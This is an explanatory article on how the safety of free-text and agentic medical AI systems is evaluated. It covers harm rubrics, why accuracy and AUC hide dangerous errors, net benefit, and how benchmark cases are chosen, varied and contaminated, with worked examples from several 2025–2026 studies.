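# Evaluating the safety of medical AI that reasons in free text over several steps

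## What a safety test of medical AI has to measure

Safety evaluation of medical AI tests whether an AI system's output could injure a patient. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary language, or products that combine an LLM with search and other software. Physicians consult them for second opinions, and patients ask them about symptoms. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use LLMs.

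Earlier medical software mostly returned a label or a number, such as a tumour flag on a scan or a ten-year risk of stroke. An evaluator can check a label against the patient's eventual diagnosis and count the mistakes. A page of advice is harder to check because it may contain eight sound recommendations but omit the most important one, with no sign on the page that anything is missing.

### Three kinds of system

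Some systems answer consultation questions from clinicians, so their advice reaches a clinician before it affects a patient. In an electronic consultation, a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist reads the record and writes back. Wu and colleagues adapted 100 of these consultations from Stanford and gave them to AI systems. One concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with protective medication beforehand. Both plans are fluent and orderly, but the grading found no error in GPT-5.5's, and Wu and colleagues present Gemini's as the weaker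 one.

Other systems advise patients directly, over several turns of conversation. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 1,200 scenarios where the models talked with simulated patients and used software tools for appointments, prescriptions and telehealth visits. They illustrate the safety problem with two hypothetical agents that receive the same request and earn the same score for workflow accuracy, because both make valid tool calls. One books an appointment without asking how bad the symptoms are, while the other asks, notices a risky drug interaction and moves the patient to an urgent telehealth visit. Among the ten models tested, pass rates for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where) ranged from 32% to 88%.

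The systems with the most freedom are agents that read health records and place orders. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks, each with a patient's record and tools for searching it, ordering drugs and tests, and writing notes. A task took 27 tool calls on average. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on all three of three attempts. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks, which involve more imaging and data analysis. The best result there was 57.3%, from Claude Code with Opus 5.5.

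These completion rates don't measure safety. An agent that gives up halfway may hurt nobody, but one that orders the wrong dose has already affected the patient's care, even if it files a tidy note. Companies are trying such agents anyway. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes work on referrals and on prior authorizations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments.

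### Why the output is hard to score

These systems all answer in free text, and a clinical question often has more than one good answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that medical educators increasingly treat management (what to do for the patient) as a separate skill from diagnosis, often with several defensible plans. Two specialists may choose different first-line antibiotics and both be right, so an evaluator can't simply compare an answer with a single reference answer. Software that counts shared words is even less reliable. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, explain that it may penalise a correct answer for its phrasing, and that even methods that compare meaning can overlook a negation or a number. Such a method might,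 for example, miss the difference between "start warfarin today" and "do not start warfarin today".

The steps also depend on one another. Take a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The agent has to find the patient's age and diagnoses in the record, calculate a stroke-risk score from them, decide whether the score justifies a blood thinner, place the order and document the plan. If it misses an old diagnosis of heart failure, the score comes out too low, and the patient may get the wrong treatment even if every later step is correct given that score. Small error rates also add up over many steps. An agent that got each of 27 steps right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 27 right in about 44% of attempts. Real steps are neither independent nor equally important, so this is only a rough guide to why long tasks fail so often.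 An agent can also reach a correct conclusion through faulty steps, and a test that checks only the conclusion will miss those faults.

A safety test also has to measure dangerous omissions. A physician can see a wrong dose and object to it, but may not notice that an answer leaves out a needed test. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". In their results, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the grading often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Scoring omissions requires first writing down what a complete answer contains, and that requirement shapes most of the methods in use.

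### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from patient safety and diagnostic testing. The examples below use two situations: a woman with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, and a triage system that sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom are having a heart attack.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | An answer the system writes in its own words, with no list of options to pick from | A half-page plan for the woman's infection |
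| Harm of omission | Possible injury because the answer leaves out something the patient needs | The plan lacks advice to return if a fever starts |
| Harm of commission | Possible injury because the answer recommends something the patient should not get | The plan includes an opioid for the pain |
| Severity | How bad the injury could be, often in tiers from mild to severe | A needless blood draw is mild; penicillin after a past life-threatening reaction to it is severe |
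| Potential harm | The harm experts judge likely if someone followed the advice as written | Reviewers judge that, without the advice to return, a kidney infection could go untreated |
| Observed harm | An injury that a patient actually suffered | The woman reaches hospital with an advanced kidney infection |
| Sensitivity | The share of ill patients whom the system flags | It sends 90 of the 100 heart attacks to emergency care: 90% |
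| Specificity | The share of patients without the illness whom the system clears | It clears 810 of the other 900 patients: 90% |
| Precision | The share of the system's flags or recommendations that are right | It sends 180 patients to emergency care and 90 have a heart attack: 50% |
| Recall | The share of what the system should find or recommend that it does; for patients, the same number as sensitivity | The woman needs five actions and the plan contains three: 60% |

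In patient safety, the term "error" usually covers acts of both commission and omission. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's PSNet, defines an error as either kind of act when it leads to a bad outcome or has significant potential to do so. If the patient escapes injury only by luck or because somebody caught the error in time, the event is a near miss. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Patient Safety Terms* defines an adverse event as an injury caused by medical care.

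Nearly every benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring procedure) measures potential harm, because no patient receives the advice. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading their harm rates as rates of real clinical events. A benchmark could overstate the danger if a clinician would add advice the model left out before it matters, or understate it if real users describe their symptoms worse than the test cases do.

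A test of free-text answers should usually count recommended actions instead of patients. Suppose experts agree that the woman with the infection needs five actions, and an answer recommends four: three from the experts' list, plus the opioid. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. The opioid, an error of commission, lowers precision, while the two missing actions lower recall. Specificity is harder to apply because it requires counting the wrong actions that the answer avoided, and that list is endless unless experts fix it in advance.

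Plain counts also give a missing leaflet the same weight as a missing emergency referral. A severity-weighted score corrects for this by giving more weight to errors that could cause worse harm. Accuracy and AUC have a similar problem. Accuracy is the share of all cases a system gets right, and AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Both can be very high for a system that misses dangerous cases.

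A rubric is a list of criteria, written for one case, that a grader uses to mark an answer. A critical item is a criterion that could seriously harm the patient if the answer fails it. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers in place of a physician, which makes it practical to grade thousands of them.

### From exam questions to free text

For several years the standard test of medical AI was an exam. The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A typical question describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a particular heart murmur, then offers five possible causes. Grading costs almost nothing because a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the answer key.

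At the end of 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported that Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, scored 67.6% on medical exam questions. The best earlier system had scored 50.3%, and the usual human pass mark was 60%. The researchers also asked clinicians to rate long answers to questions from the public. The clinicians judged that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, against 6.5% of answers by other clinicians, a more than fourfold difference that the exam score did not show. For Med-PaLM, a version that the researchers adapted to medicine, the figure was 5.8%.

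Scores on the licensing exam kept rising. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) list 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 and measured 94.7% for the best models of 2026, with human experts at 87%. The best models still trail the experts on MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, at 83.8% against 90%, so it is the licensing exam that has little room left for improvement. A perfect score may not even be desirable. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practicing physician reviewed samples from four common question sets, including MedQA, and found many questions that were ambiguous or unanswerable as written, for instance because an image was missing.

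High scores are also partly due to the multiple-choice format. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites earlier findings that models sometimes pick the right option even when key parts of the question are missing. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models the same 2,576 questions with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them, and the two medically specialised models lost the most. Part of the drop is probably because some questions depend on their answer choices. One MedMCQA item asks which "of the following" ultrasound findings has the highest association with a chromosomal abnormality, and it has no definite answer without the list. But every model lost at least about 24 points, which seems too much to attribute to wording alone.

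Exam scores are useful for judging safety only if they predict performance on real patients, and they seem to predict it poorly. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a leading model's success on exam items only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between exam items and real cases.

Researchers responded by building tests that are closer to clinical work. HealthBench (2025) provides physician-written rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, and NOHARM rates the harm in consultation advice. MedAgentBench (2025) gave agents 300 tasks in a virtual health record, though most needed only a single step, such as looking up one lab value. PhysicianBench followed in 2026 with longer tasks. This realism requires expert labour. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that tests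 that rely on fixed cases or on material that experts write by hand are costly to extend to new conditions and to update when clinical standards change.

### The stages of an evaluation

McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to begin with the research question and, ideally, to fix the endpoints before they see any results. For a system that writes free text, the work then goes roughly in this order:

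1. Evaluators choose cases that resemble the intended use, and vary them to see whether the answers change when they should and hold steady when they should not.
2. Physicians judge which actions would help or harm the patient in each case, and how badly.
3. They turn those judgments into a rubric and mark the critical items.
4. Where the system works in several steps, evaluators also examine its trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, queries and orders and of the replies it received.
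5. Physicians or an LLM judge grade the answers. If a model does the grading, physicians grade a sample as well, to find out how far the two agree.
6. Evaluators estimate how often severe failures occur. This takes repeated runs, because the same question can produce a different answer each time, and many cases, because the worst failures may be rare.
7. The system meets real clinical work, often at first in silent mode, where it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Trials with clinicians or patients can follow, and monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

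## Why accuracy and AUC hide dangerous errors

Developers of medical software that returns a label or a risk estimate usually report accuracy and AUC, and they now report accuracy for language models too. Each metric summarizes a whole test in one number that does not depend on how much harm the mistakes would do. This problem arises even with a simple alarm, and free text complicates it further.

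### Two alarms with the same AUC

If TP (true positives) counts the ill patients whom the system flags, TN (true negatives) counts the healthy patients whom it clears, and n counts all patients, then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / n

Many systems give each patient a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients (higher sensitivity) but also causes more false alarms (lower specificity). The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under this curve. AUC equals the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

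In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill. Alarm X catches 40 of them and also sounds for 190 of the 950 healthy patients. Alarm Y catches 32 and sounds for 38 healthy patients. Each alarm has a single setting, so its ROC curve consists of two straight lines, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AUC is (0.80 + 0.80) / 2 for X and (0.64 + 0.96) / 2 for Y. Both equal 0.80, although Y misses 18 ill patients and X misses 10.

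Accuracy does distinguish the two alarms, but the worse one scores higher. X classifies 80% of patients correctly and Y 94.4%. An alarm that never sounds would score 95%, because 95% of the patients are healthy, but it would miss all 50 who are sick.

### Weighing a missed patient against a false alarm

Which alarm is better depends on what happens after it sounds. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a cheap blood test, but a lot if it leads to an operation.

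Decision analysts express this trade-off as a threshold t, the lowest risk of illness at which one would act. Call the benefit of treating an ill patient B and the harm of treating a healthy one H. At a risk of exactly t the two balance, so t × B = (1 − t) × H, and the harm of a false alarm is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a true one. Someone who acts at a 2% risk accepts up to 49 false alarms for each ill patient found, and someone who acts only at 20% accepts up to four. Net benefit uses that ratio as a price, with FP (false positives) counting the false alarms:

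net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

A net benefit of 0.036 is equivalent to finding 36 ill patients among 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The useful comparison is with acting on everyone and acting on no one, two policies that need no software.

| | Alarm X | Alarm Y | Never sounds | Always sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught, of 50 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 50 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 190 | 38 | 0 | 950 |
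| Accuracy | 80% | 94.4% | 95% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Net benefit at t = 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Net benefit at t = 0.20 | −0.008 | 0.023 | 0 | −0.188 |

Alarm X is better at t = 0.02, where Y barely improves on alerting everyone, but Y is better at t = 0.20, where X is worse than having no alarm. X finds eight more ill patients than Y but raises 152 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra ill patient found. That is acceptable at t = 0.02, which means accepting up to 49 false alarms per ill patient found, but not at t = 0.20, where the limit is four.

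Because the two alarms have equal AUCs, they have the same net benefit at t = 0.05, the share of patients who are ill. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that treating sensitivity and specificity as equally important implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence of the disease, which is rarely where a doctor would put it. Accuracy equals the share of healthy patients plus the net benefit at t = 0.5. Ranking systems by accuracy therefore means ranking them for a doctor who acts only when illness is at least as likely as not, and few doctors would require that much certainty before investigating a possible heart attack.

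Another popular score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number. It is 0.29 for X and 0.53 for Y, so Y scores higher whatever the disease or treatment. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two requirements. A measure should have its best expected value when the predicted risks are correct, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. Only F1 failed both requirements.

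Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, as a decision curve. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) is a guide to reading these curves through precision (also called positive predictive value) and calibration. In the example, 40 of the 230 patients for whom X sounds are ill, so its precision is 17.4%. Anyone who needs a risk above 17.4% before acting should therefore ignore the alarm, because X's net benefit is negative above that threshold.

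### What else AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a system divided every risk by 100, a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be given a risk below 1%, but the AUC would stay the same. AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated system, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out to be ill.

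Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Its AUC was 0.91, which most readers would call excellent, but there were 23% more cancers than its risk estimates implied. Surgeons would usually choose the more extensive operation if the estimated risk was at least 10%, and 20 of the women with cancer fell below that threshold.

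The researchers then recalibrated the model, adjusting its predicted risks to fit these patients without changing the order in which it ranked them, so AUC could not change. Sensitivity improved, meaning the model missed fewer cancers, but accuracy and most other summary measures of classification got worse. Anyone who judged the model by accuracy would have rejected the correction.

AUC also averages over every possible threshold, while a clinic uses one or two. Two systems with the same AUC can behave very differently at the threshold in use, as X and Y do. A published AUC also may not hold in other settings. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies how AUC varies between settings, which is a reason to retest a model at hospitals that were not involved in building it.

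An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system fails. The ten ill patients whom alarm X misses might be a random mix, or they might be the only ten people with diabetes in the sample, whose heart attacks came without chest pain. In the second case, sensitivity would be zero for people with diabetes but still 80% overall. AUC would be 0.80 in both cases. Researchers in medical imaging named this problem hidden stratification around 2020. A well-known example is software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the positive images in a public dataset already showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The software did worse on patients without a drain, the people it was supposed to find.

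Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can have strong discrimination (the ability to rank patients, which AUC measures) or good calibration after deployment and still worsen outcomes. They call these cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict that patients with a certain tumour will do badly, leading doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly because they weren't treated, which makes the prediction look accurate.

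Van Calster and colleagues write that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC), even when a disease is rare. But they object to using it to judge whether a model is useful, because no AUC is high enough to show that a model will improve decisions. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, net benefit across reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the disease. The guidance has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

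### Cutting free text down to one label

That advice assumes a model that outputs a probability for one yes-or-no question. A page of medical advice contains many decisions and usually no probabilities, so an evaluator has to reduce it to a single label before computing accuracy.

Consider a man with a swollen calf who became breathless this morning, and whose record mentions a bleeding stomach ulcer last month. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Four systems all name it:

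- One sends him to the emergency department and warns the doctors there about the ulcer, because the standard treatment is a blood thinner.
- Another books a scan for next week and gives no advice about what to do until then.
- Another sends him to the emergency department but tells him to take some leftover blood thinners first.
- The last gives good advice, but bases the diagnosis on a long flight that he never took.

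If the label is "correct diagnosis", all four answers count as correct and accuracy is 100%, even though the answers include a dangerous omission, an unsafe addition and a lucky guess. If the label is changed to "sends the patient to emergency care", the answer that delays the scan is marked wrong, but the other two faults still go undetected.

To compute AUC, an evaluator also needs a score that ranks the cases. They can ask the model to state a percentage, or run the same question many times and count how often the answer is the same. The AUC then measures how well that score sorts patients, but it doesn't assess the rest of the model's advice.

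Net benefit transfers somewhat better, but it applies to only one decision at a time. An evaluator could use it for emergency referral, with a low threshold, and separately for surgery, with a high one. A complete plan may contain a dozen such decisions, and someone with clinical knowledge has to list them and judge the harm of getting each one wrong.

### Accuracy and high-risk errors in radiology

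In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of how far accuracy and safety diverge in practice. They built RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-based radiology questions, and SaFE-Scale, a procedure for testing models on them under different conditions. They deliberately kept the multiple-choice format because a fixed list of options lets a radiologist judge in advance how dangerous each wrong answer would be.

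Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally, even when some are more dangerous than others. For example, one question describes a newborn girl with a small right lung and an abnormal blood vessel running beside it. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains to the wrong place. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because each would lead to the wrong treatment. The third names an overlapping condition and would not by itself change her care.

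Wind and colleagues tested 34 models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They measured accuracy, how often a model chose a high-risk wrong option, and how often it showed "dangerous overconfidence", meaning that it kept choosing such an option when they repeated the question. They ran each question 20 times for most models, and at least 19 of the 20 runs had to agree for a four-option question to count. The table gives averages over the 34 models.

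| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from a radiology reference site (standard retrieval) | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report that an AI agent compiled from the same site (agentic retrieval) | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's short explanation, written with the answer in mind | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
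| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

If a hospital switched from standard to agentic retrieval, accuracy would rise by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors would also rise by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points.

Results on individual questions suggest how this happens. The agent compiled one report per question, and every model received it. On one chest question, about 18% of the models chose a high-risk wrong option with standard retrieval, and all of them did with the agent's report. On a head and neck question, the share fell from 53% to zero. A shared source of evidence can evidently cause or prevent high-risk errors in many models at once, and an average over 200 questions mostly cancels these effects out.

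The subspecialty results are a small example of hidden stratification. Compared with the question alone, agentic retrieval raised accuracy on abdominal questions from 76.2% to 85.7% and cut high-risk errors from 10.8% to 6.1%. On the more than 40 chest questions, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 69.1% and high-risk errors rose from 16.1% to 18.3%. A chest clinic that relied on the overall figure would therefore have installed a system that was worse for its patients. Nuclear medicine did worst, with high-risk errors rising from 31.3% to 38.8%, but it had only 11 questions.

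Models with equal accuracy can also differ in dangerous overconfidence. Without retrieval, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B both had 79.9% accuracy, and their high-risk error rates were close, at 8.0% and 9.0%. Dangerous overconfidence was 3.0% for Qwen (6 questions) and 8.0% for Llama (16 questions). The difference matters because a user might hope to catch errors by asking twice. Across all the models, that check would have helped little, because the average consistency score without retrieval was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

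The study's title somewhat overstates its results, though. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk, so large gains in accuracy came with large falls in high-risk errors. The radiologist's explanations show this most clearly. Accuracy and high-risk errors diverged where the differences were small, and those differences are the least certain. A change of 0.7 points is between one and two questions per model, and Wind and colleagues did not run formal significance tests on it.

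The danger labels are also disputable. Using the same rules, a second radiologist labelled 69% of the options high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that runs up to 1, was only 0.29. The second radiologist agreed with 269 of the first's 289 high-risk labels, so most of the disagreement is about options that only the second considered high-risk. The true rates could therefore be much higher than the published ones, and the comparisons between conditions might also change.

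### Exam items against hospital records

RadSaFE-200 shows what accuracy misses within one test. Accuracy on a test may also fail to carry over to patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the study mentioned earlier that compared MedQA exam items with real cases. "Construct validity" is a psychology term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

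For each exam question, they searched the records of a large academic hospital for the correct answer, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten doctors' notes that included it in the plan. They then asked the models to make the corresponding decision from these real notes, without answer choices.

GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam and 28% on the records. Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, so the ranking of the two models reversed. The researchers also calculated how often each model was right on the real cases that matched exam questions it had answered correctly. If exam knowledge carried over fully, that figure would be close to 100%. For GPT-4 it was 29%, so the model was barely more likely to be right on these cases than on the records as a whole. For Llama 3 it was 56%, modestly higher than its 48% on all the records.

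Alaa and colleagues describe the overall relationship as a modest correlation. However, the accuracy figures they publish for seven models give a correlation between exam and record scores of about −0.06, which is effectively zero. Seven models are too few to establish much, and the experiment has other weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28% score partly reflects missing answers rather than wrong ones, which have different implications for safety. Two cases that share a final diagnosis may also require quite different reasoning. The models are now old, and a 2026 model's score might drop much less between exam and record.

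The experiment still gives reason to doubt exam results as evidence of safety. Like the exam, it measured accuracy, but on real records. Exam results did not predict that accuracy, and harm should be harder to predict.

The December 2025 version of NOHARM graded 31 models on the potential harm of their consultation advice. Wu and colleagues compared the models' severity-weighted safety scores with their scores on public benchmarks. Safety correlated with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (r = 0.61), and with LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers (r = 0.64). No other benchmark they checked, including MedQA, had a statistically significant link to safety.

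Squaring those correlations shows that each benchmark accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. If both scores were normally distributed and two models were picked at random, the one with the higher benchmark score would also be the safer one about 71% of the time. That is better than chance, but it's a weak basis for choosing a system that advises on patients.

No benchmark correlated significantly with completeness, the share of cases in which an answer included every action whose omission could cause at least moderate harm. This may be partly because nearly all models score close to the top of some exams, such as MedQA, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. Questions that ask for a single letter also can't test whether a model would leave out a necessary action, and omissions caused most of the severe errors in the study.

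### What accuracy is still good for

Accuracy remains worth measuring. Exam-style tests are cheap to grade and easy to reproduce, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Despite their results, Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to compare new models, because few researchers can install a system in a hospital to test whether it helps. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each one predicts real performance. Researchers could then choose the benchmarks that predict it well, without any patient data leaving the hospitals.

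Because the correlations are positive, a model that does badly on medical questions is unlikely to give safe advice. A low score is therefore a reason to stop the evaluation before physicians spend weeks reading the model's answers.

In a multiple-choice test, accuracy limits how often a model can make high-risk errors. A model that is right 99% of the time can make them on at most 1% of the questions, because every harmful answer is also a wrong one. That limit doesn't hold for free text, where an answer can name the right diagnosis and still recommend a dangerous dose.

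## Choosing the cases and varying them

A test can only reveal mistakes that its cases give the system a chance to make. If every case states the patient's allergies in the first line, the test won't show whether a model overlooks an allergy on page six of a record. Evaluators have to decide where the cases come from, how hard they should be and who may see them in advance. They can then change details of each case and see how the answer changes.

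### Sources of cases

Exam vignettes are the easiest cases to obtain and grade. They include every fact the answer depends on and leave out most distractions, so they don't test whether a model can detect missing information.

Case reports and picture quizzes in medical journals describe real patients, often with the original images. Editors tend to choose unusual or instructive cases, so rare diseases are overrepresented. Many cases are also online with their answers, so AI companies may have collected them as training data.

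Real consultations are closer to what clinicians ask an AI system. Wu and colleagues drew NOHARM's 100 cases from 4,356 electronic consultations in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians read random samples from ten frequently consulted specialties and picked 149 cases that had enough detail and mattered clinically. They rewrote each one to hide the patient's identity, changing details such as the exact age or lab values but not the clinical problem. Specialists then reviewed the cases and edited 61% of them, making minor changes to the recommendations or adding missing details. The final set has ten cases per specialty, and every reviewer approved all of them.

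These cases keep much of the clutter and uncertainty of real questions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added details may have made the cases easier for both models and physicians. Most of the original questions were about puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, so a good score is weak evidence that a model handles emergencies well.

### Simulated patients: Doctorina MedBench

A written consultation gives the system all its information at once. Patients who type into a chatbot may report their chest pain but forget to mention their blood thinner. A safe system has to ask about such missing details, and testing whether it does requires a conversation.

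*Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built by the company that makes Doctorina, an AI doctor. Physicians on the team wrote synthetic cases, each with an opening statement and further facts. A second language model plays the patient and may reveal those facts only when the system asks a relevant question. If the case doesn't contain the answer, the simulated patient says no or that it is unsure. The researchers compared Doctorina with GPT-5 on 254 cases, giving GPT-5 only the instruction "Imagine that you are a doctor. Make a diagnosis or diagnoses."

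| | GPT-5 with one instruction | Doctorina |
|---|---|---|
| Average exchanges with the patient | 0.66 | 11.85 |
| At least one correct final diagnosis | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| Share of the expected alternative diagnoses named | 23.6% | 46.7% |
| Treatment accuracy | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Cases with no critical safety failure | 98.8% | 99.6% |

GPT-5 usually answered straight after the opening statement and still named a correct diagnosis in 86.6% of cases. The opening statements must contain enough information for most of the diagnoses, so for diagnosis at least, the set tests questioning less than its design suggests. The gap in treatment accuracy is larger, but nobody had asked GPT-5 for a treatment. The safety figures are based on three failures against one, and a case counted as a pass if no safety condition applied to it.

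Kozlova and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't show Doctorina to be better than GPT-5 with equivalent instructions, and that they did not validate the automated grader against independent physicians. They also excluded seven of the 261 attempted cases because one of the systems did not finish, and in six of those it was Doctorina. Counting those six as failures would lower Doctorina's diagnostic accuracy to about 89%, although ending without a diagnosis can be right when there is too little information.

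### Difficult real cases: ClinEdge

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, chose cases for their difficulty instead. An orthopaedic surgeon led the selection of 32 real cases, nearly all with an X-ray or other image. Each had to contain something that experienced clinicians expect to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily missed second fracture or a history that conflicts with the image. The answer key was what happened to the patient. The surgeon graded all 224 answers from seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade.

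Only 47 answers passed, or 21%. The best two systems passed eight cases each and the worst two passed five each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, a 73-year-old woman who had received a knee replacement three years earlier had knee pain after a fall. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant but disagreed about which bone was broken, and two unnecessarily recommended replacing the implant.

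All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions most of them picked the same wrong option. A physician who checks one system's answer against another's would get little protection on cases like these.

Six scenarios appear twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as a free-text question, so the 32 cases come from 26 scenarios. In 16 of 42 comparisons (38%), the same system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute these differences to the format, but some are probably random. They tested each system only once on each version, and they also saw systems change their answers to the same case from one date to another.

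No physicians took the test, so there is no human pass rate to compare with the 21%. Sharma and colleagues disclose that they may sell evaluations on the unpublished cases, which gives them a financial interest in the test being seen as difficult.

### Why a hard set cannot give a failure rate

Doctorina's 91% and ClinEdge's 21% are results for particular collections of cases, so neither is the share of a clinic's patients who would get good advice.

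If 5% of a clinic's cases are hard and a system fails on 80% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.9%. A test of only the hard cases would give a failure rate of 80%. To convert one rate into the other, an evaluator needs to know how common hard cases are and how often the system fails on the easy ones. ClinEdge provides neither, and Sharma and colleagues write that nobody should read its failure rates as everyday error rates.

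Choosing cases that one developer's model gets wrong distorts comparisons as well. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of the same 1,000 cases, and 40 of those failures are shared. If A's developer builds a test from A's 100 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although the two are equally good. ClinEdge may have a mild version of this problem. Several wrong options in its multiple-choice questions match answers that the systems under test gave in free text, so those systems would be especially likely to choose them.

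NOHARM isn't a random sample either. Physicians chose the cases partly for clinical significance, and each specialty contributes ten cases regardless of how many questions it receives. An evaluator who wants the failure rate at a particular clinic needs a random sample of that clinic's cases. A sample enriched with hard cases also works if the evaluator knows how likely each case was to be selected and weights the results accordingly.

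### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included its questions or answers. The score then partly measures memorization, and the model may do much worse with a new patient.

One way to look for contamination is to remove information that a question needs. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions with medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. Many of those questions can evidently be answered from the text alone. The researchers therefore picked 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was essential. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would give 20%.

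Memorised answers could explain the excess over 20%, but so could skilful guessing, because some diagnoses are more common than others and the options contain hints. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced and no image, GPT-5 fell to 20%. A model that remembered the correct diagnosis should still have picked it. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5 had been inferring the answer from the original options or recognising the question by them, since the question's text may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

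The prompt also told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, which is what a patient would want, and scored 3.4%, the worst in the group.

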